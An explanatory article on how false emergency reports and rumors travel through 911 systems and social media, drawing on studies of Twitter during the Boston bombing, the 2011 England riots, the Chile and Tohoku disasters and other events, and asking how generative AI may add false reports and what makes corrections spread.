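# AI-generated false reports in emergency response and how corrections spread

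## What is a false report in an emergency, and how does it travel?

A false report in an emergency is an untrue claim about the emergency. It can be an honest mistake, a hoax or the output of a machine. A rumor is a claim that circulates before anyone has confirmed it, and it may well turn out to be true. In the first minutes of an emergency, almost everything is unconfirmed. Fire crews and police set out based on one caller's report, and residents decide whether to leave home because of a post or a neighbor's message. Some of those claims are wrong. A correction is any message that says an earlier claim is false, and it may come from an official, a news outlet, a platform or another user.

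### The path of a report

Suppose a driver in the United States sees a plume of steam above a warehouse, mistakes it for smoke, and calls 911 to report that the building is on fire with people inside. A second driver photographs the plume and posts the picture online with the caption "warehouse on fire".

The call goes to an emergency communications center. The country had more than 8,900 of these centers in October 2021, according to Transform911's *Transforming 911 Report*. A call-taker answers and records what the caller says. The call-taker asks for the location first and, under the procedure in Dauphin County's *What Happens When I call 911?*, must always confirm it, regardless of what the screen shows. The call-taker then asks structured questions about the emergency. *What Happens When You Call 911*, from CRESA, a dispatch agency in Washington State, tells callers that their answers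 determine whom to send, how many units, how urgently, and what the crew should know before it arrives.

The Next Generation 9-1-1 System Initiative's *System Description and Requirements Document* (2007) already listed calling back and verifying the location among the call-taker's tasks. The call-taker can also see whether anyone else has phoned about the same thing, or ask a question twice and compare the answers. *Managing Swatting in Your Center*, a guide from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, suggests asking callers whose reports sound invented why there is no background noise. But the call-taker still can't see the warehouse, and the driver would pass all these checks because she is sincere, consistent and calling from the right place.

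Call-takers settle many calls themselves. In one study cited by Transform911, they resolved half without a dispatch. The rest go to a dispatcher, who sends police, fire or medical crews. In some centers, one person does both jobs. At CRESA, the dispatcher and the call-taker work at the same time, so a fire engine may be on the road while the caller is still answering questions. In the simulated call in Fayette County's *Anatomy of a 911 Call*, the call-taker types further details into a shared computer record, and the dispatcher verifies them before passing them to the crew. This gives the dispatcher a second chance to catch an error, but the chance is limited because the dispatcher works largely from what the call-taker wrote.

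By this point, one woman's impression of a plume has become a typed entry with a code and a priority level. Transform911 reports that different call-takers give the same type of call different priorities, and that unclear calls end up in categories such as "unknown trouble", which typically bring a police response. A call-taker's wording may also prime officers to use force. The *Recommended Minimum Guidelines for Initial Public Safety Telecommunicator Training* (2026) call for teaching new call-takers how heavily crews rely on this information, and treat missing or inaccurate details as a danger to the crew.

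The crew are the first people in the chain who can see the scene for themselves. What they see is independent evidence, meaning it does not come from the same source as the report, and when it supports the report it is independent confirmation. At the warehouse, the check takes seconds once the engine arrives. Checking a report of a gunman behind a closed door takes far longer and endangers everyone present.

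If the fire had been real, someone would have taken command. The first responder on the scene is in charge until the incident ends, a more senior responder takes command, or the commander appoints a successor, according to the US Federal Emergency Management Agency's course *Public Information Officer Awareness*. The incident commander hears from several crews and, in a larger incident, from an emergency operations center where staff from different agencies share what they know. The commander can therefore compare accounts, which the call-taker and dispatcher could not do with a single call.

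The public information officer speaks to the press and the public on the commander's behalf. According to FEMA's *National Incident Management System Basic Guidance for Public Information Officers* (2020), the officer gathers and verifies information, coordinates with other agencies, and releases the information once the commander has approved it. The officer also watches news and social media and forwards whatever looks relevant to the people managing the incident. The second driver's photograph can therefore reach the service without a call-taker having asked any questions about it.

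FEMA therefore gives these officers a three-step check for online material. First, they ask whether the information is plausible, timely and original. Second, they judge the source, checking posts by members of the public more closely than those from verified accounts. Third, they consider how the claim could affect the response and the agency's reputation, so that they can flag a dangerous rumor early. FEMA also wants approval to be quick enough not to delay accurate information, which is sensible because the photograph circulates unanswered until the official message appears.

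Members of the public can post without anyone's approval, and most of them cannot check much. Someone who lives across the road can look out of the window, but a reader ten miles away can only judge the picture and the person who shared it, and may call 911 to be on the safe side. A call from someone who has only seen the photograph adds no evidence, but it can make the report look more credible, because CISA lists being the only call about an incident as one possible sign of a hoax. The call-taker has to find out whether callers saw the plume or only the post, and may not have time to ask in a busy hour.

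### Mistakes, hoaxes and disinformation

The first driver made an honest error, but if she had invented the fire, the same report would have been a hoax. In *The Impact of Misinformation on Social Media*, Hilberts, Govers and colleagues (2025) also use intent to distinguish misinformation, which is inaccurate information spread without meaning to deceive, from disinformation, which is false information shared in order to deceive. By that definition a hoax call is disinformation, but people tend to keep that word for deliberate falsehoods aimed at the public, often for a political or strategic purpose, and call a made-up emergency a hoax.

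These labels describe the speaker's intent, so a report's label can change as it passes from person to person. Someone who fabricates a picture of a flooded hospital is producing disinformation, but a worried nurse who shares it because she believes it is making an honest error. A call-taker or information officer rarely knows which of the two they have received, but this hardly matters for the first decision, because the urgent question is whether the hospital is flooded. "Rumor" means that nobody has confirmed the claim, whatever the speaker's motive, so the report of the warehouse fire is a rumor until someone goes to look.

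Swatting is the hoax with the gravest immediate consequences. The caller reports a hostage-taking, a bomb or a shooting so that armed police go to an innocent person's address. CISA traces swatting to pranks among video gamers and notes that callers now also use it to intimidate people or to draw police away from another place. It works because emergency services, with good reason, treat a call as genuine until someone shows otherwise.

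A false alarm is a report or system output that indicates an emergency or damage where there is none. Most are not malicious. Fire services in England recorded 251,852 false fire alarms in 2024, according to the International Fire and Safety Journal's *Fire and rescue services in England attend 600,000 incidents*. They break down by origin as follows.

| Origin of the false alarm | Number in 2024 | Share |
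|---|---|---|
| Equipment, such as automatic detectors | 179,735 | 71% |
| Calls made in good faith | 66,232 | 26% |
| Malicious calls | 5,885 | 2% |

Machines were therefore producing most of the false fire reports in England without generative AI. The figures cover only one country and one kind of emergency, and a count of incidents treats an alarm set off by burnt toast the same as a malicious call that sends out every crew at a station. Still, they are a reason not to assume that every false report comes from someone lying.

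The opposite mistake is the missed emergency, a real emergency that someone dismisses, overlooks or answers too late. Dispatch professionals use related terms for errors in sorting calls. Over-triage means sending a responder when nobody needs one, and under-triage means underestimating the urgency or risk. A center that demands more proof before sending anyone will cut its false alarms but, unless the proof is very good, miss more real emergencies. Missed emergencies are also harder to count, because one that a service overlooks may leave no trace in its records.

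Correction lag is the time between the first appearance of a false report and its correction. Say the photograph of the plume goes up at 3:00, a warehouse employee replies at 3:10 that it is only steam, and the fire department posts a denial at 3:40. The lag is ten minutes to the first correction and forty to the official one. Either measure is valid, but a comparison between two events means little unless it uses the same one for both. Hilberts and colleagues found in their review that false claims often spread faster than official corrections.

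### What researchers can observe

Crisis informatics is the study of how people and agencies produce, share and use information in emergencies. Reuter and Kaufhold (2023), in *Crisis Informatics*, date its growth into a large research field to about 2006. They sort communication into four flows: citizens to citizens, authorities to citizens, citizens to authorities, and authorities to one another. The photograph of the plume belongs to the first flow and the 911 call to the third. Researchers follow these flows mainly through social media posts, interviews and surveys, and agency logs, each of which gives a partial view.

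The posts studied have come overwhelmingly from Twitter, now X, because its data was easier to access. Twitter gave anyone a live random sample of 1% of all posts and a way to filter for particular ones, as *Processing Social Media Messages in Mass Emergency* (2014) explains. Most other large platforms offered the public nothing comparable. When Hilberts and colleagues searched in 2024 for English-language studies of misinformation in particular natural disasters, eight of the nine that met their criteria still concentrated on Twitter.

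People use different platforms for different things, so this is more than a sample-size problem. Reuter and Kaufhold report that during the 2013 floods in Europe, people used Twitter more for water levels and situation updates, and Facebook's closed and half-closed groups more for volunteering, donations and emotional support. In the 2018 floods in Kerala, India, WhatsApp was the main channel for finding safe places. A false report that spread through private groups there would barely appear in a collection of public tweets.

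Timing is another weak point. *Tracking the Spread of Misinformation on Twitter after Crisis Events*, from emCOMP at the University of Washington, uses more than 10 million tweets collected over seven days for the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, but collection began a few hours after the explosions. Measuring correction lag requires knowing when a false claim first appeared, and the earliest claims may have appeared before collection began.

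Since then, X has ended free access to its data feed, which *Engage and Mobilize!* (2025) notes has complicated the work of researchers and emergency managers. *Design and evaluation of an agentic workflow for crisis-related synthetic tweet datasets* (Delos Reyes, Douglas and Kitamoto, 2026) describes data collection as increasingly restricted and costly, and points out that existing datasets come from particular past disasters whose features may not carry over to the next one. The richest measurements date from before generative AI came into wide use, and comparable data for the years since are harder to get, which makes it difficult to tell what the technology has changed.

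Agency logs cover steps in a report's path that posts don't show, but they record what call-takers entered, which is not always what crews found. Only 15 of 37 US centers in a 2021 survey cited by Transform911 had a policy for updating a call's code to match its outcome. Centers without one blamed their software, short staffing and a lack of information from crews. At such a center, the warehouse call could stay in the log permanently as a building fire, and a researcher using that log would undercount false reports. Interviews and surveys can recover details that logs omit, such as why a dispatcher doubted a caller, but they depend on memory and usually involve few people.

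### Where generative AI comes in

Generative AI is software that produces text, pictures, sound or video on request. Developers train it on very large collections of existing material, from which it picks up patterns such as which words tend to follow which, or how smoke looks against a sky. It uses these patterns to compose new material that fits the user's instructions. Synthetic media is text, images, audio or video that AI has generated or altered, and it can show or describe events that never happened.

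Because tweets had become harder to collect, Delos Reyes and colleagues had a small Google language model write posts about earthquakes. They took pairs of labels, a place and a level of damage, from real tweets about six earthquakes and asked the model to write a new post for each pair. A second program checked that each post named the place, that its wording matched the intended damage, and that it was not too similar to posts already accepted. Failed drafts went back to the model with the reason for the rejection. The posts were meant for testing software that reads locations and damage from social media. But the model needed only a place name and a damage level, and a user could supply both for an earthquake that never happened.

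Generative AI can introduce false information into emergency reports in three ways. People can send synthetic calls or images to emergency services, and they have more ways to do this as newer 911 systems accept text, pictures and video as well as voice. People can also show the public fabricated disaster material, which may then reach the information officer or, through worried residents, the call-taker. Finally, the AI tools that agencies use, for instance to translate a call or sift through posts, can make errors, so a false report can begin inside the service even when the caller told the truth.

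## How fast did false reports spread before generative AI, and how late did corrections come?

The best measurements of how false reports spread come from Twitter during emergencies between 2010 and 2015. At that time, people had to write every false report and find or doctor any picture that went with it. These measurements are the baseline for judging whether AI has made things worse.

Some research teams counted the posts that spread a false report and the posts that corrected it, while others measured how long the correction took to appear. The two measures can lead to different conclusions, because a correction can appear within an hour and still reach almost nobody.

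### The first hours

On April 15, 2013, at 2:49 pm, two bombs exploded near the finish line of the Boston Marathon and killed three people. At about 6:30 pm NBC News correctly tweeted that one of the dead was an eight-year-old spectator. The child was a boy, but about 45 minutes later a Twitter user lamented the death of an eight-year-old girl who had been running the race. Within minutes somebody else had added a photograph of a girl running.

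*Rumors, False Flags, and Digital Vigilantes* (Starbird, Maddock and colleagues, 2014) reconstructed this sequence from 10.6 million tweets, and *Characterizing Online Rumoring Behavior Using Multi-Dimensional Signatures* (Maddock, Starbird and colleagues, 2015) reanalyzed the same collection with finer categories. Tweets about the story peaked at 9:50 pm, about two and a half hours after the first post, at nearly 2,300 every ten minutes. By 10:45 the next morning, 90% of them had been posted. Corrections were rare until the story peaked, and reached their own peak less than an hour later at 56 every ten minutes. The true volumes were probably higher, because Twitter's feed gave the researchers at most about 50 tweets a second in the busiest hours.

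Another Boston rumor spread slowly for hours before it surged. Sunil Tripathi, a 22-year-old student, had been missing since March 16, and his family was using social media to look for him. On April 18 the FBI released grainy photographs of two suspects, and a few users thought one of them looked like Tripathi. From 8 pm until 2 am people posted the idea one to three times a minute, mostly as speculation. Shortly before 3 am, users began to write, falsely, that the Boston police had named him over their radio. Within twenty minutes the rate went from 40 false tweets per ten minutes to 4,690, and some established media outlets repeated the rumor. Nobody had found new evidence against Tripathi, who had died weeks before the bombing, but the rumor now seemed to come from an official source.

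These were unusually large rumors, but a fast start was normal. Starbird and colleagues cite a 2010 measurement by Kwak and colleagues, who found that half of all retweets (forwarded copies of a tweet) came within an hour of the original and three quarters within a day. In *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media*, Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues (2015) found that posts about rumors not yet confirmed or disproved drew a burst of retweets in the first few minutes, which faded in less than twenty minutes. Users retweeted early posts supporting such a rumor more than any other kind. They retweeted denials least, whether the rumor was true or false.

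Sticking to reputable accounts did not help much either. Zubiaga and colleagues ranked users by their ratio of followers to accounts followed, and 38 of the top 42 were news organizations. High-ranking accounts were more likely to support a rumor than to challenge it, even when the rumor was false. They usually attached a link or a quotation, so their posts looked well founded.

### How long the correction took

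The correction with the best-documented timing comes from the riots in England in August 2011, which began in the Tottenham district of London and spread to other cities over five days. Procter, Vis and Voss (2013), in *Reading the riots on Twitter*, worked with 2.6 million tweets from 700,000 accounts. Twitter had supplied the tweets to the Guardian, whose journalists chose the 54 hashtags used to collect them. Software grouped each tweet with its retweets. At least two people then coded each group under study as a claim, counterclaim, request for information or comment, and a third settled disagreements.

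The team followed seven rumors. They ranged, as Dant and Richards (2011), in *Behind the rumours*, recount, from army tanks in the City of London to a claim that the riots began when police beat a 16-year-old girl. Only one of the seven later proved true, according to Poynter's report on the *Guardian* project. One of the false ones was that rioters were attacking Birmingham Children's Hospital. Procter and colleagues list these tweets, with the number of times each one circulated:

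| Time on August 8 | Minutes since first listed tweet | Content | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19:03 | 0 | Police are moving to protect the hospital from a hooded crowd | 53 |
| 19:20 | 17 | Gangs are trying to get in | 39 |
| 19:31 | 28 | Rioters are making for the hospital | 146 |
| 19:48 | 45 | The writer's girlfriend has phoned her ward there and all is quiet | 42 |
| 19:53 | 50 | The hospital faces the city's central police station | 53 |
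| 20:13 | 70 | A local radio station and the chief medical officer say there was no attack | 41 |
| 20:41 | 98 | This and several other riot rumors are false | 67 |

On these figures, the first denial came 45 minutes after the rumor, and one that cited an official came after 70. The researchers selected notable tweets, so someone may have objected earlier. Within two hours, tweets challenging the rumor outnumbered those supporting it. But it took more than 24 hours for a mainstream news organization to tweet a report from the local police.

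People had seen police gathering near the hospital and inferred an attack. The tweet about the police station countered this by pointing out that police are always near that hospital. The rumor was relatively easy to correct because a hospital has telephones and hundreds of people inside who can say what is going on. The Guardian concluded that Twitter users often dispelled rumors within two or three hours, "particularly if the counter-evidence is strong". Procter said, in the University of St Andrews' *Scottish computer expertise proves Twitter innocent in English riots*, that news media had also picked up unverified stories from social media, and that some of these went unchallenged.

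Zubiaga and colleagues report a less encouraging figure, from a wider range of events. Journalists on their team followed nine news stories. Five were breaking events, including the 2014 hostage-taking in a Sydney café, the Charlie Hebdo shooting in Paris and the Germanwings crash in the Alps. The other four were rumors the team already knew about, and not all of them related to emergencies (one concerned a secret Prince concert in Toronto). The journalists read heavily retweeted posts and marked those that introduced rumors. They later labeled each rumor true, false or unverified and, where they could, identified the tweet they judged to have settled it. The team then randomly sampled 330 threads, each made up of an opening tweet and its replies. Of these, 159 concerned true rumors, 68 false ones and 103 unverified ones.

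The median false rumor took more than 14 hours to debunk, compared with about 2 hours to confirm the median true one. Zubiaga and colleagues attribute the difference to how hard it is to disprove a claim, which is plausible. One good photograph confirms that a shop is on fire, but somebody has to search the building to refute a report of a second gunman.

These medians are rough. The journalists found a settling tweet for only 129 of the 227 threads whose rumors turned out true or false. Some of the others may have been settled outside Twitter or after the collection ended. The 129 threads cover just 41 separate stories, so there are far fewer independent cases than the sample size of 330 suggests. The 14-hour figure is the time to a decisive tweet, which is a stricter test than the first correction. The first listed denial of the Birmingham rumor came after 45 minutes, but it was one man's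 report of a phone call, and a careful journalist might have wanted more evidence.

In a well-known case during Hurricane Sandy, a false report spread from Twitter to television. On the evening of October 29, 2012, as the storm came ashore, the account @ComfortablySmug tweeted that the trading floor of the New York Stock Exchange was under more than three feet of water. CNN reported the flooding on air, citing a National Weather Service message board. Someone who read the tweet and then heard CNN would have thought that two sources agreed, although neither had seen any flooding. The exchange denied the report, and CNN withdrew it. Starbird and colleagues recall that a blogger later praised Twitter users for their "savage correction" of the account's falsehoods, but that many users had retweeted those falsehoods during the tensest part of the storm. Neither their team nor Zubiaga's timed these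 steps, so the case is better evidence of how the report spread than of how long the correction took.

### Did the crowd correct itself?

The idea that Twitter users collectively weed out false reports goes back to the magnitude 8.8 earthquake that struck Chile on February 27, 2010, and set off a tsunami. In *Twitter under crisis* (2010), Mendoza, Poblete and Castillo studied 4.7 million tweets from the following days, including tweets from accounts in Santiago's time zone and others that contained words connected with the disaster. They chose seven stories that reliable sources later confirmed and seven that proved false, each with roughly a thousand tweets or more. They read the tweets, leaving out identical retweets, and sorted them by whether the writer affirmed, denied or questioned the story.

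*Predicting information credibility in time-sensitive social media* (Castillo, Mendoza and Poblete, 2013) restates the earlier finding that 97.1% of the sorted tweets about the true stories affirmed them and 0.3% denied them. Of those about the false stories, 32.3% affirmed, 53.8% denied and 13.9% questioned them. The 2010 paper concluded that the Twitter community "works like a collaborative filter of information". Procter and colleagues thought their results from England were broadly consistent with this.

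To study rumors about the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, Starbird and colleagues searched their collection of tweets for words typical of each rumor, such as "girl" together with "running". They coded each distinct tweet as misinformation, correction or other, applied that code to all its copies, and counted every copy. The last column of the table below excludes retweets and uses later coding by Maddock and colleagues. It counts speculation and hedged repetition as false posts, and skeptical questions as corrections.

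| Boston rumor | False tweets | Corrections | Ratio with retweets | Ratio without retweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A girl died running the marathon | 90,668 | 2,046 | 44:1 | about 2:1 |
| Navy SEALs or military contractors carried out the bombing | 3,793 | 212 | 18:1 | about 23:1 |
| Sunil Tripathi was a bomber | 22,819 | 4,485 | 5:1 | about 3:1 |

Much of the apparent disagreement between the Chile and Boston findings comes from whether retweets are counted. Retweets made up 97.6% of the false Boston tweets about the girl, but only 48.2% of the corrections. If retweets are excluded, as the Chile team did, the ratio of false tweets to corrections in Boston falls from 44:1 to about 2:1.

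The Chilean figures are also weaker evidence that crowds correct themselves than they first appear. One false report, a tsunami warning for the port of Valparaíso, accounted for 605 of the 836 denials. Without it, tweets affirming the other six false stories outnumber denials by about 2 to 1, much the same ratio as for the girl in Boston. One of those six was a report of looting in some districts of Santiago, which 218 tweets affirmed and 2 denied.

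Both ways of counting are valid. Distinct tweets show how many people wrote a denial, while retweets come closer to showing what readers saw. An emergency service concerned about what residents believe should therefore give more weight to retweets.

The counting rule doesn't explain everything, because false tweets about Navy SEALs and contractors outnumber corrections just as heavily when retweets are excluded. Part of the reason is that 699 of the tweets were identical copies, probably sent with a button on a web page, which the Chile team would have discarded. Without them, there are still about 17 false tweets for every correction. This rumor also spread differently from the others, staying at two tweets an hour or fewer until April 17, when users began linking to an article on InfoWars, a conspiracy site. It was still spreading five days later. Starbird and colleagues noticed that the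 people who corrected it mostly talked to each other about how foolish the speculation was, and rarely to the people who believed it.

Maddock and colleagues tentatively sort the four Boston rumors into types, a hypothesis based on a single event. The story of the girl, and a similar one about a woman who died just before her boyfriend could propose, spread like internet memes, with an emotional photograph, nearly identical wording and little discussion. They call the SEALs rumor a possible conspiracy theory type. The accusation against Tripathi was an attempt to work out what had happened, in which people argued and offered evidence. It was the only one of the four where corrections eventually overtook falsehoods. Corrections nearly caught up at 5:21 am, as users passed on a statement from NBC that Tripathi was not a suspect. They moved ahead at 6:48, as users spread the Associated Press's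 report naming an actual suspect, about four hours after the false claim about the police radio.

Distance from the scene probably also matters. The Chile collection leaned toward people in Chile, some of whom could see for themselves whether a water tower had fallen. The Boston collection included anyone in the world who wrote "marathon" or "bomb". The Tripathi rumor, which users managed to correct, had eight tweets with a location in the Boston area, while none of the other rumors had more than one. This evidence is thin because fewer than 1% of the tweets on each rumor carried a location.

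The evidence supports only a modest version of the idea that crowds correct themselves. In both Chile and England, users challenged false rumors far more often than true ones. In Boston, however, the corrections reached fewer readers than the false reports did.

There is also a problem with using denials as an early warning. The Chile team counted four days of tweets together, and a denial written after everyone knows the answer is no help to someone deciding in the first hour. Zubiaga and colleagues separated tweets from before and after the settling tweet. Before it, users tended to support a rumor whether it was true or false. Denials outnumbered support in only one situation, namely when a false rumor had already been debunked. (The size of this tendency is uncertain, because the paper reports a negative median for a ratio that by its own formula can't fall below zero. The count of stories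 does point the same way.)

Deferring to the authorities would not always have worked either. In Chile, Twitter users quickly and correctly reported that a tsunami had struck the coastal towns of Iloca and Duao, but the government at first ignored it. The tsunami turned out to be among the most devastating parts of the disaster.

A quick correction isn't enough by itself to stop a false report from spreading. In the Boston story about the marriage proposal, people shared a real news photograph of a man comforting an injured woman, with a false account of who they were. The first tweet correcting that account appeared hours before sharing of the photograph peaked. Why some corrections spread, including official denials and platform notes on posts, is a separate question from when they appear.

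### A false report as two waves

Murayama, Wakamiya and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling the spread of fake news on Twitter*, tried to capture this life cycle in an equation. They assume that a false report first spreads like any other news. At some point, which they call the correction time, most users realize that it is false. From then on the falsehood is itself the news, and it spreads in a second wave. The rate at which tweets about the story appear at time t is the sum of the two:

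λ(t) = p₁(t)h₁(t) + p₂(t)h₂(t)

The factor h₁(t) measures how many people have recently come across the story. It adds up the earlier tweets, weighting each one by its author's number of followers and by how likely a follower is to react after that much time. The likelihood stays level for five minutes and then falls away slowly. The factor p₁(t) measures how ready people are to pass the story on:

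p₁(t) = a₁[1 + r sin(2π(t + θ₀)/24)]e^(−t/τ₁)

Here a₁ is how strongly the story attracts interest. The bracket makes activity rise and fall over 24 hours, since people sleep, with r setting the size of the swing and θ₀ its timing. The last term makes interest fade to about 37% of its starting level after τ₁ hours. The second wave has the same form, with its own strength a₂ and fading time τ₂, but starts at the correction time t_c. Each tweet counts towards only one wave, depending on whether it was posted before or after t_c.

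A computer then finds the values, including t_c, that make the observed tweet times most probable. It uses only those times and follower counts, not the tweets' wording, so the correction time is inferred from a change in the timing of posts.

The researchers tested the model on false reports that spread after the earthquake and tsunami that struck Japan's Tohoku region on March 11, 2011. They used a sample of 17 million Japanese tweets from March 12 to 24. From a published list of 80 false reports, they kept the 19 that had more than 300 tweets and could be tracked for more than 36 hours. These included claims that seaweed protected people from radiation, that an infant in Ibaraki had starved to death, and that Turkey was giving Japan 10 billion yen. For each report, they fitted the model to the first half of the period and used it to predict the second half.

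The two-wave model's predictions were off by an average of 2.40 tweets per hour, 42% less than the 4.12 for the same model with a single wave. It was more accurate on 17 of the 19 reports. The median error fell by much less, from 1.99 to 1.80, so the model's main advantage was avoiding large errors. The single-wave model tended to predict that people would keep posting when they were losing interest. For 79% of the reports, the second wave was less effective at attracting posts than the first. The paper suggests this is because the original story was more surprising than the news that it was false.

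The median inferred correction time was 37 hours, and the middle half of the reports fell between 31 and 61 hours. To check these times, Murayama and colleagues counted words such as "false rumor" in the tweets. For two of the reports, one that Japan had refused aid from Taiwan and one about a cartoonist's enormous donation, use of these words peaked close to the inferred time.

The 37-hour figure is better read as the time when the conversation about a long-lived falsehood shifted toward correction than as the usual correction lag after a disaster. The first objection may have come a day earlier. The study included only reports that could be followed for more than a day and a half, which excludes any that users quickly stopped. Its fitting procedure also searched for the correction time only between 10% and 90% of the way through the observation period, so it could not have returned an answer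 of a few minutes. Because the Tohoku data lacked follower counts, the analysis treated every user as having one follower.

### What a delay costs

A hypothetical example illustrates why the first hours matter so much. Suppose the share of a false report's eventual audience who have seen it after t hours is 1 − e^(−t/3). Exposure then rises steeply at first and levels off later. The 3 is invented, and the curve was not fitted to data.

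| Correction appears after | Share of the audience already exposed |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 28% |
| 2 hours | 49% |
| 14 hours | 99% |

A correction that comes 2 hours after a false rumor starts could still reach half of the audience before the rumor does. At 14 hours, roughly the median for false rumors in Zubiaga's sample, it could reach only the last 1% in time, however widely it circulated. Correcting an hour sooner also helps far more early on. Moving the correction from 2 hours to 1 protects about another 20% of the audience, while moving it from 14 to 13 protects less than half of one percent.

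The real curve almost certainly has a longer tail than the illustrative one. Kwak and colleagues found that a quarter of retweets came more than a day after the original tweet, by which time practically everyone on the illustrative curve has seen the report. The story of the girl in Boston took about fifteen and a half hours to receive 90% of its tweets, and the illustrative curve is above 99% by then. Late corrections are therefore more useful than the table implies, and they can also change the minds of people who have already seen the falsehood.

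In an emergency, though, people may act on a false report long before a correction reaches them. In Birmingham, 45 minutes passed between the first listed tweet and the first listed denial. That is short compared with other delays in this research, but a parent with a child on one of the wards could have driven to the hospital in that time.

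## What makes a correction spread, and when does it fail?

A correction works best when an account that readers already trust posts it early, in plain words, on the channel that carried the false report. Many corrections fail because the people who spread the falsehood stay silent. In one emergency, a large number of denials may have done more harm than the rumor.

### People who learn they were wrong

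People who pass on a false report are well placed to correct it, because their followers are the people who saw it, but few do. In *Rumor Response, Debunking Response, and Decision Makings of Misinformed Twitter Users*, Wang and Zhuang (2018) studied four false rumors, two from the Boston Marathon bombing and two from Hurricane Sandy, including one that the stock exchange had flooded. They recorded how users who posted about each rumor first reacted, and what those who spread it did after others debunked it.

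| What users did | Lowest and highest share across the four rumors |
|---|---|
| **First reaction, all users who posted** | |
| Spread the rumor | 86% to 91% |
| Asked whether it was true | 5% to 9% |
| Expressed doubt | 1% to 9% |
| **After the debunking, spreaders only** | |
| Deleted the tweet | 3% to 10% |
| Posted a clarification | 0% to 20% |
| Did neither | 78% to 97% |

The first three rows may overstate how gullible Twitter users were. University at Buffalo's *During disasters, active Twitter users likely to spread falsehoods* (2018) points out that the data leave out people who saw a rumor, disbelieved it and scrolled on. The last three rows don't have this problem, since they cover only people who had already spread the rumor.

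Arif and colleagues (2017) studied why people don't correct rumors they have spread, using tweets from two crisis events and interviews with fifteen of the people who posted them. Jung, Ross and Stieglitz (2020) report in *Caution* that, in this study, most users who had affirmed a rumor took no corrective action, either because they were still unsure whether it was false or because they saw no need. Fifteen interviews can't establish how common each reason is, but both are believable. Someone who retweeted a claim among fifty others that evening, for example, may not feel responsible for it.

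A user who wants to fix a mistake can delete the post, publish a correction or reply to whoever spread the claim. On Twitter, only deleting the post also removes its retweets. But screenshots survive, and followers who already believe the claim never learn why the post disappeared. A new post can explain the mistake, but the old one stays up and many people will see only one of the two.

In an American Press Institute survey of people who got news on Twitter, 43% of those who had come across a false tweet said that a later tweet from the same source had alerted them, and 62% said they had found out from a source outside Twitter. These figures exclude people who never discovered that a tweet was false.

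### What an official denial can do

During the hostage-taking at a Sydney café in December 2014, a radio host said that federal police were raiding homes in Lakemba, a largely Muslim suburb. The officers were on a prearranged tour of a mosque. Andrews, Fichet and colleagues (2016) traced 1,279 tweets about the supposed raids. The University of Washington, where they worked, reports that 38% of the tweets affirmed the rumor and 57% denied it. Nearly all the affirmations came in the first 80 minutes, and most of them stemmed from five widely retweeted accounts.

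After the Australian Federal Police posted a single sentence calling the reports incorrect, tweets about the rumor rose to one per second. All of them were denials, 90% were retweets of the police, and tweets supporting the rumor never returned to their earlier level.

The team's other case began on a Saturday afternoon in January 2015, when flight-tracking websites picked up what looked like a hijacking code from a WestJet plane flying from Vancouver to Mexico. The likely cause was an instrument error on the ground. The airline had no communications staff on duty, but one member of its social media team noticed the rumor from home after about 20 minutes. WestJet couldn't contact the plane during its final descent, but it was almost certain the signal was wrong. It denied the hijacking at once and confirmed the denial five minutes later. The rumor drew more than 27,000 tweets in all, but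 it faded rapidly.

WestJet took a risk, because if its denial had been wrong, the source people trusted most would have spread a false report. It later wrote more template tweets that staff could post without a manager's approval. That seems a sensible way to save time, provided the templates let staff say the company is still checking.

Both cases are successes, so they show that one official post can end a rumor, but not how often this happens. One post could do so partly because a handful of accounts supplied most of the posts on each side. Many of the accounts that drove the rumors presented themselves as "breaking news" services but did not confirm stories as journalists usually do. An agency that answers quickly gives the same retweeters a correction to share instead.

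People also need to believe a correction. *Is Citizen Journalism Better than Professional Journalism for Fact Checking* (Zeng, 2019) found that users of the microblogging site Weibo commonly questioned the credibility of official denials after the 2015 explosions in the Chinese port city of Tianjin. Weibo's system for users to verify claims together had limited effect.

Denials on Weibo seem to have worked better in early 2020. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Know It to Defeat It*, examined 408 health rumors from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic and 238,554 posts debunking them. Using a statistical test called Granger causality, they found that the past number of debunking posts improved forecasts of how much people would discuss a rumor, and that debunking tended to reduce discussion. The size of the effect depended on the timing, who did the debunking, and whether the rumor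 played on fear or hope. The test can't rule out a common cause, such as a television report that both prompts denials and reduces discussion of the rumor.

The wording of corrections may matter too. Chua, Cheah and colleagues (2016), in *Collective rumor correction on the death hoax of a political figure*, analyzed tweets from the day a false report of the death of Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's first prime minister, went viral. Both the rumor and its corrections relied on credible-looking sources, but the corrections, unlike the rumor, were unambiguous and unemotional. This finding describes the corrections but doesn't show that calm ones spread further than angry ones.

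Some agencies also keep rumor-control pages, which list false claims with an answer to each. FEMA opened one during Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and has done so in later disasters. But most of the evidence for official corrections concerns social media accounts. According to a National Science Foundation post excerpted in infoDOCKET's *How Rumors Spread on Social Media During Weather Disasters* (2018), FEMA and other official accounts can stop rumors, especially when they act quickly. A post can appear in the feed of someone who doesn't doubt a rumor, but people usually have to look for a web page.

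The pages may still help by giving other people something to link to. Jung and colleagues cite a study of hurricanes Harvey and Irma in which most corrections by individual users drew on news agencies or government organizations, but tweets affirming the rumors got more attention than tweets debunking them.

### Five rumors at the Hamburg summit

Protests against the G20 summit in Hamburg turned violent in July 2017. Jung and colleagues collected 736,577 German-language tweets from those days. They chose five widely noticed false rumors that the police or the fact-checkers of *Tagesschau*, Germany's main television news program, had debunked during the summit. They then coded the 6,095 relevant tweets by hand.

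| Rumor | Tweets spreading it | Tweets correcting it |
|---|---|---|
| Police were planning to use nuclear weapons (a satirical story) | 2,335 | 41 |
| Police were using army tanks | 840 | 584 |
| A firecracker had permanently blinded an officer | 279 | 513 |
| Police had raided the Rote Flora, a left-wing venue | 181 | 247 |
| Protesters had attacked a hospital | 54 | 488 |

Corrections outnumbered false tweets for three of the five rumors, even with retweets included. In Boston, false tweets were well ahead when retweets were included. Official accounts explain much of the difference. The Hamburg police posted eight corrections, which drew 873 retweets, and these made up nearly half of all correcting tweets in the table.

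The rumors that people corrected faded soon afterwards. Tweets about the tanks fell below 50 an hour within about two hours of the peak in corrections. The hospital rumor started at 5 pm and was over by about 11 pm, after corrections peaked at 9 pm. Jung and colleagues conclude that early and vehement corrections are most likely to stop a rumor.

That conclusion calls for some caution, because the satirical story also peaked and quickly subsided, although hardly anyone corrected it. The comparison is imperfect, since most readers probably knew the story was a joke. But interest in any rumor eventually fades, so some of the decline after a correction would have happened anyway.

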